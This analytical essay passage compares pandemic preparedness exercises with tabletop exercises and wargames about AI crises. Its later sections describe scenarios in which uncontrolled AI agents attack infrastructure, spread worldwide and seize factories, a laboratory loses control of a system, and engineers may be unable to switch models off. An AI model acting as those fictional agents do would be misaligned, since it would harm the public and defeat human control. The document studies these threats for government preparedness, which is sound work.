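Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, wants more functional exercises. She told Stern that many failings during COVID-19 arose because governments had not practised enough of the capacities they supposedly had. A Dutch influenza exercise in 2019 illustrates her point. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024) reports that it dealt mostly with communication and coordination between managers and left little room for real dilemmas. Participants later said that it was nothing like the pandemic.

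Crimson Contagion only partly supports Nuzzo. The exercise revealed the unanswered requests because states really sent them, but a functional exercise tests only the period it covers. The CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. An exercise that started 47 days later, on 7 March, would have skipped the whole failure of the CDC's test. Wroblewski had taken part in Crimson Contagion, so her complaint about overlooked laboratories came from experience.

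Inglesby complains that too many exercises protect participants from feeling demoralised, when they should be "exercising to the point of failure". Scotland's 2015 Silver Swan exercise fits his complaint, since its designers chose case numbers that were "largely manageable". Nuzzo warns that people who are overwhelmed stop taking part, and compares exercises to weightlifting, where nobody starts with the heaviest bar. A series of exercises can meet both concerns if the same people play each time and the scenario gets harder, but the designer of a single exercise has to choose between them. Clade X ended in catastrophe because of its script, not because of the players' decisions.

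The choice of disease also affects what planners learn. The CDC told the Senate committee that it had held 15 pandemic exercises between 2010 and 2019, and 13 of them concerned influenza. Influenza is comparatively easy to plan for because drugs and vaccine factories for it already exist. In Crimson Contagion, the government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, and one class of antiviral drugs worked. Planners who practise only with influenza may never consider what they would do without a vaccine or effective drugs.

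More varied exercises would not be enough by themselves. Rietveld and colleagues note that Britain had held exercises on coronaviruses, yet the government based its early response to COVID-19 on influenza scenarios.

### What evaluations measure

Exercises are common, but there is little good evidence about them. In a 2018 WHO survey, 42 of 104 countries had tested their influenza plans in an exercise during the previous five years, and 86 per cent of those used tabletop exercises. Thornton and colleagues describe evaluations of two large British exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande and colleagues, 2024) reports on PanPRET-1, a tabletop exercise that the WHO designed for countries to adapt. The computer simulation in the last row comes from Reddin and colleagues.

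| Exercise | Participants | What evaluators recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Swan, Scotland, 2015 | 662 | Feedback and a survey | 90% of respondents said it had mainly or completely met its objectives |
| Cygnus, UK, 2016 | 950 | Debriefs and questionnaires | 70–90% agreed that it had achieved its aim; 22 lessons |
| PanPRET-1, Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia, 2022–23 | 145 in total, 21 to 57 per country | A survey in three countries, comments in Lebanon | Most ratings favourable; unclear roles and other gaps in plans |
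| Computer simulation of an influenza outbreak, 2013 | 6 role-players | Answers before and after | Participants more likely to say their organisation needed to improve |

These evaluators recorded opinions and gaps in plans, but none measured whether participants did better in a crisis. High ratings are also easy to misread. Cygnus aimed to assess how well prepared Britain was, so it could fully achieve that aim by showing that Britain was unprepared.

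Reddin and colleagues found the same weakness in the wider literature. Most of the reported benefits were gaps identified and lessons shared, and only a few studies found lasting effects on people's work or on a real response. In the closest thing to a real test, a 2020 study by Skryabina and colleagues examined two British health exercises held shortly before the 2017 terrorist attacks in Manchester and London. Staff said the exercises had helped them practise their roles. But few people responded to the study, they were judging their own preparation, and a bombing, unlike a pandemic, overwhelms hospitals in minutes.

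A designer could get better evidence of change, at modest cost, by timing a task. If officials need nine days to authorise a second diagnostic test in the first exercise and two days in the next, something has improved. Comparing them with a similar group that had not practised would make the result more convincing.

### Exercises since COVID-19

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took part in at least two exercises in 2022. At the Munich Security Conference in February, players had to develop a vaccine quickly and distribute it fairly. At a meeting in Brussels later that year, current and former foreign ministers dealt with misinformation and public resistance to precautions. Toner told Stern that some of the Brussels players "kept coming back to" what their countries had done about COVID-19. The designers had corrected some of Event 201's omissions, and now had to stop players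 from treating the new scenario as a repeat of COVID-19.

Britain has gone further in trying to make someone responsible for following up on exercises. The government did not release its report on Cygnus, but the Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020. A month later the government told Parliament that publication was not in the national interest, then published a report in October. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* therefore call on governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, a plan listing the steps to be taken and who will take them.

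Exercise Pegasus was the first large test of this approach. It simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island over three days in September and October 2025, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), a record of parliamentary business. Thousands of people took part. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that, in feedback from a preparatory tabletop exercise, 17 local emergency forums had raised problems including inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

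The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) drew on early findings from Pegasus, and HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment behind it at around £1 billion. The Inquiry was also pressing for a new strategy, so Pegasus was not the only reason for the investment. The government has promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise's third day. That would miss the Inquiry's three-month limit even if the limit ran from the final phase, on recovery, which ministers planned for summer 2026. Ministers have also guaranteed one major national exercise a year, with published findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* (2026). If they keep that promise, Britain's practice will be closer to Taiwan's routine.

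### Mistaken for a prediction or a plan

Publicity draws attention to an exercise, but it also exposes the scenario to people who will misunderstand or misuse it. On 24 January 2020 the conspiracy website InfoWars claimed in a headline that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted up to 65 million deaths via coronavirus". Below it, the site claimed that the foundation had funded the owner of a patent on the virus. *New Coronavirus Wasn't 'Predicted' In Simulation*, by FactCheck.org, reported that the patent covered a weakened form of a poultry coronavirus, developed by a British institute for a vaccine. Others went further and treated Event 201 as the rehearsal for a pandemic that its hosts had planned.

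The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security issued its denial the same day, adding that it was "not now predicting" 65 million deaths from the new virus and that the inputs to its model did not resemble that virus. The reply was accurate, but the scenario had carried a disclaimer from the start, and the story had spread anyway because a headline with the word "coronavirus" and a death toll was enough to spread it.

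Designers can make such misreadings harder. They can label every slide and every minute of video as fiction, so that any clip still carries the label. They can invent places, as the designers of Pegasus did, and give a range of outcomes with the assumptions beside it instead of one memorable number. They can also prepare a plain explanation before a similar event occurs, since the first few days matter most.

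Secrecy is a poor alternative. The British government refused to publish the Cygnus report, which led to a leak, a legal challenge and suspicion that it was hiding more. A sensible compromise is to let the players talk in private, which also makes them more candid, and then publish the scenario, the findings and a list of who has agreed to fix what.

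## Using the format for AI crises

There is almost no published evidence that designers of AI exercises copied Clade X or Event 201. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, that looks much like Clade X, but it cites neither pandemic exercise. Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a think tank, proposed simulation exercises for organisations that work on AI risk and listed many related projects, but mentioned neither. *Rehearsing the Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a digital simulation of an election crisis, comes closest to an acknowledgement. The simulation's designers drew partly on one member's experience of "a biosecurity drill for pandemic preparedness", which could be any of dozens of such drills.

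RAND's exercise resembles Clade X in that players sit as the senior committee of the National Security Council, hear briefings and advise an absent president, while the facilitator plays the national security adviser. But RAND credits the design to its own "Day After" format, which its researchers described in a book in 2003, fifteen years before Clade X. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, has different origins. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it in the tradition of military wargaming and of scenario planning, which Herman Kahn pioneered at RAND in the 1960s and Shell used during the 1973 oil crisis.

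The pandemic and AI exercises share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which is one of eight donors that RAND names for its AI work. Open Philanthropy also funded the exercise on AI and biology that Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) describe, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative held with the Munich Security Conference. The shared funding doesn't show that the exercises share a design, since Open Philanthropy funded work on several possible catastrophes.

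### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each session took two hours and required no preparation from the 11 to 14 players. They represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate the real officeholders.

At the first meeting, players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

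The players' answers depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

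A week later in the scenario, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

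Smith and colleagues concluded that the United States needs to analyse AI models and attacks faster, make its infrastructure more resilient and write a response plan beforehand. The finding about attribution is the most convincing, because the question of who was responsible came up in all four runs and clearly changed what players wanted to do. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism is weaker evidence, because the designers had already spread the agents around the world before the second meeting, much as the designers of Clade X had fixed its death toll.

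The mix of players also limits the findings. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND's analysts made small changes to the scenario between runs, then decided from notes which issues had mattered most. Players wanted a long list of things, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, but the format gave them no reason to choose between these and anything else.

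Repeating the exercise was still an improvement on a single showpiece. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications that any worldwide response would depend on, so a designer who held one session would have had a good chance of missing this. RAND also plans runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. If those groups make no better use of the second hour than the original groups did, fast attribution is less useful than players believed.

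RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the series. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the one closest in subject to Clade X. In ten runs, 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, whereas discussion after Clade X had turned to vaccines.

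### A wargame and some government exercises

Intelligence Rising works as a wargame, though its designers call it a tabletop exercise. In the standard version, four teams represent two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort between branches of AI. Teams commit to their choices before seeing one another's, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then works out the results using scores for each team's budget and its hard, soft and cyber power, and sometimes rolls a die.

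Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. States losing the AI race often used force to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced systems. Teams constantly stole AI models and research secrets from one another. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

These lessons come from the reflections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged the players' actions and helped to write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the observation that players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States mainly shows how Westerners imagine China. Like the pandemic planners who had learned from SARS, the designers modelled the field as it looked when they began. They left start-ups out of the main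 cast, although start-ups later built some of the best AI systems.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had a narrower aim in June 2024, when it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 people from agencies and companies spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA used this exercise and a second one that September to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. The sharing is voluntary, and having a playbook doesn't mean people will follow it. But CISA set itself a modest task and finished it within seven months, which is more than most of the pandemic exercises led to. An exercise about AI agents taking over factories is unlikely to produce such a concrete result.

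Other governments have begun to take part. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day of scenarios that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted with a think tank in spring 2025. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use.

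### A cabinet or a mixed cast

A cabinet is the natural choice for an exercise about authority, because only a government can order a national shutdown or negotiate with Beijing. But while a government employs many of the experts needed in a pandemic, companies have most of the expertise in an AI crisis and run the systems. The players in Robot Insurgency noted that they would depend on AI laboratories for talent and on network owners for information. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which an American company announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asks for government support. Much of what players wanted to do depended on whether the claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims itself.

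If no companies take part in an exercise, its designers decide how the companies behave. Players acting as a cabinet can then order a developer to switch off its model and move on, without learning that the developer might refuse or that hospitals might rely on the model. This would repeat Clade X's mistake with its diagnostic test, which worked without problems in the scenario.

Including company staff creates other problems. They may lobby, and they have reasons not to reveal weaknesses in front of competitors. Officials may be less frank too. The European players had to consider acting against a developer their own government had funded, which meant admitting a failure of oversight. They would probably have found this harder to discuss with the developer's staff present.

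Putting the two groups in separate rooms would solve most of this, but it would require a second facilitator and a longer session. Officials would play the cabinet, and people from the industry would play a fictional company. The company team might know, for example, that its engineers saw the model behave oddly a month earlier, and would have to decide whether to tell the government. The designers would then learn something about disclosure that they could not learn from slides.

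### A fixed script or an opponent

A virus evolves, but it can't learn a government's plans and adapt to them. Hostile states and criminals adapt to what their opponents do, and a capable AI agent might as well. A script therefore leaves out more of an AI crisis than of a pandemic. In Robot Insurgency, the script has the agents everywhere by the cabinet's second meeting, even if the cabinet isolated exactly the right data centres at the first.

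Scripts are cheap and the same for everyone, so RAND could run many sessions and compare them. When players face an opponent, much depends on the person who judges the moves. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for instance, differed on how to handle the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

An opponent doesn't guarantee fresh thinking either. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2021) described an exercise meant to help European Union diplomats confront a taboo subject. It warned that policymakers who routinely use such exercises learn to steer them towards their existing aims. Experts had tried to prevent this by pairing colleagues as opponents, but that also reinforced old biases.

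It is also unclear who could play an AI agent more capable than anyone in the room. Designers can't make the player smarter, but they can compensate with other advantages, such as access to the cabinet's messages and an hour to make a decision that the cabinet must make in five minutes. Language models can already play text-based wargames, and using one as the opponent would make it practical to run the exercise many times, though the results would partly reflect that model's tendencies.

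A few branches are probably enough for a two-hour exercise. The designers can write two or three versions of the second meeting and choose one based on what the players did at the first. This keeps the runs comparable and gives players some reason to take their decisions seriously.

### The pace of events

The early meetings in Clade X were about two weeks apart because an epidemic takes weeks to grow. Nobody knows the right interval for a rogue AI. If the agents doubled their number every day, they would multiply by 128 in the week between Robot Insurgency's two meetings, and the second meeting might still matter. If they doubled every hour, a single copy would become more than a billion in 30 hours. They would probably run out of suitable computers before then, and the second meeting could only be about recovery. Designers should choose a rate and state it, because the rate determines which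 decisions are still worth making.

One argument for a fast-moving simulation is that time pressure quickly shows whether people know whom to call. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes an April 2025 exercise in which participants played American agencies and foreign governments. They had to respond in real time to ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. The institute concluded that existing methods of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of such threats.

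But time pressure also encourages guessing and can hide how hard it is to recognise a crisis. The European officials spent time debating whether the growing number of cyberattacks was a national emergency or an ordinary operational problem, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. An exercise that opens with deaths in Los Angeles skips that debate. Gradual crises, such as widespread job losses, would need meetings set months apart.

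AI progress can also make a scenario out of date. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed. When Intelligence Rising's designers built the game in 2019, they made AI advance faster than they expected, to unsettle the players. The game's pace turned out to be closer to reality than their forecasts.

### Uncertain attribution

In Clade X the origin of the virus hardly affected the medical response, because doctors can treat patients and trace contacts without knowing where a virus came from. In Robot Insurgency the right response depended on whether China was responsible. The players' problem can be simplified to a choice between confronting China and cooperating with it. Let *p* be the probability that China is responsible, *A* the harm from confronting it wrongly and *B* the harm from cooperating with it wrongly. Confrontation has the lower expected harm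 only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If a needless confrontation would be four times as harmful as misplaced cooperation, players should be more than 80 per cent sure that China is responsible before they confront it.

Before the discussion, a facilitator can ask each player to write down how likely it is that China was responsible and how sure the government should be before acting. Two players who disagree about the response may agree about the evidence and differ only about the risk of war, a disagreement that more intelligence would not settle.

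If the culprit is left unknown, players can spend half the session guessing what the author had in mind. RAND avoids this by naming the culprit at the second meeting. But real investigators may never be so certain, and a cabinet may have to live for months with a response based on a guess. Designers who run an exercise several times could give different groups different culprits, and some groups none, to see which early decisions players could reverse once they learned more.

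### Estimating harm without an epidemic model

Rivers could build a model for Event 201 because epidemiologists had records of earlier outbreaks and equations that fitted them. No AI system has caused a comparable catastrophe, and RAND invented the 26 deaths in Los Angeles for its scenario. An invented number is enough to start a discussion, but a government deciding how much to spend on manual backups for its power stations needs some idea of how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do.

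Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that the people who write scenarios should not be the ones who estimate their likelihood and cost. Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
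3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a revised figure for the overall risk.
5. The agency publishes the account and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new account, and the process starts again.

Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. An American government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT on a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the wind direction. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

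If a type of catastrophe occurs on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who studies only past events, and has probability π of thinking of this type anyway, will on average leave out (1 − π)λξ. Suppose an AI attack on the power grid would happen once every 200 years on average and cost $400 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, and an analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of the attack would on average miss $1.5 billion of that. All estimates also leave out catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

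Separating the two jobs helps because detail makes a story both more convincing and less probable. If five things must happen in turn, and each has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent. An underwriter with no stake in the story is more likely to notice this than its author. In Clade X, one team wrote the story, the questions and the recommendations.

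The main weakness is that nobody can check the estimates without a real catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues accept that "there is no reality check". In their model, they assume that such errors average out to zero, which makes the estimate of the total less precise but not biased. But if all the underwriters wrongly believe that engineers can always switch a model off, their errors will be in the same direction, and further rounds won't correct them. The precedent also supports only half of the proposal, because the underwriters in the terrorism programme were asked mainly about losses, not probabilities. Insurers know roughly what buildings and medical care cost, but they don't have comparable knowledge of how often AI agents will escape control. It also isn't sensible to estimate the probability of a bomb on one corner on one morning, so underwriters would have to consider a class of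 similar attacks. The agency would have to keep these classes from overlapping to avoid counting some losses twice.

The designer of a single exercise can use the same separation without involving insurers. Several outsiders could independently estimate the scenario's likelihood and harm before the exercise, and the organisers could publish the range of estimates. If the likelihood estimates ran from one in 50 to one in a million, readers would at least see how uncertain the likelihood was.

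Carpenter and colleagues also want accounts that include at least one decision that could have prevented the loss. The outsiders could then estimate the harm twice, for instance with and without a working shutdown switch, and the difference would be a rough estimate of how much harm the switch would prevent.
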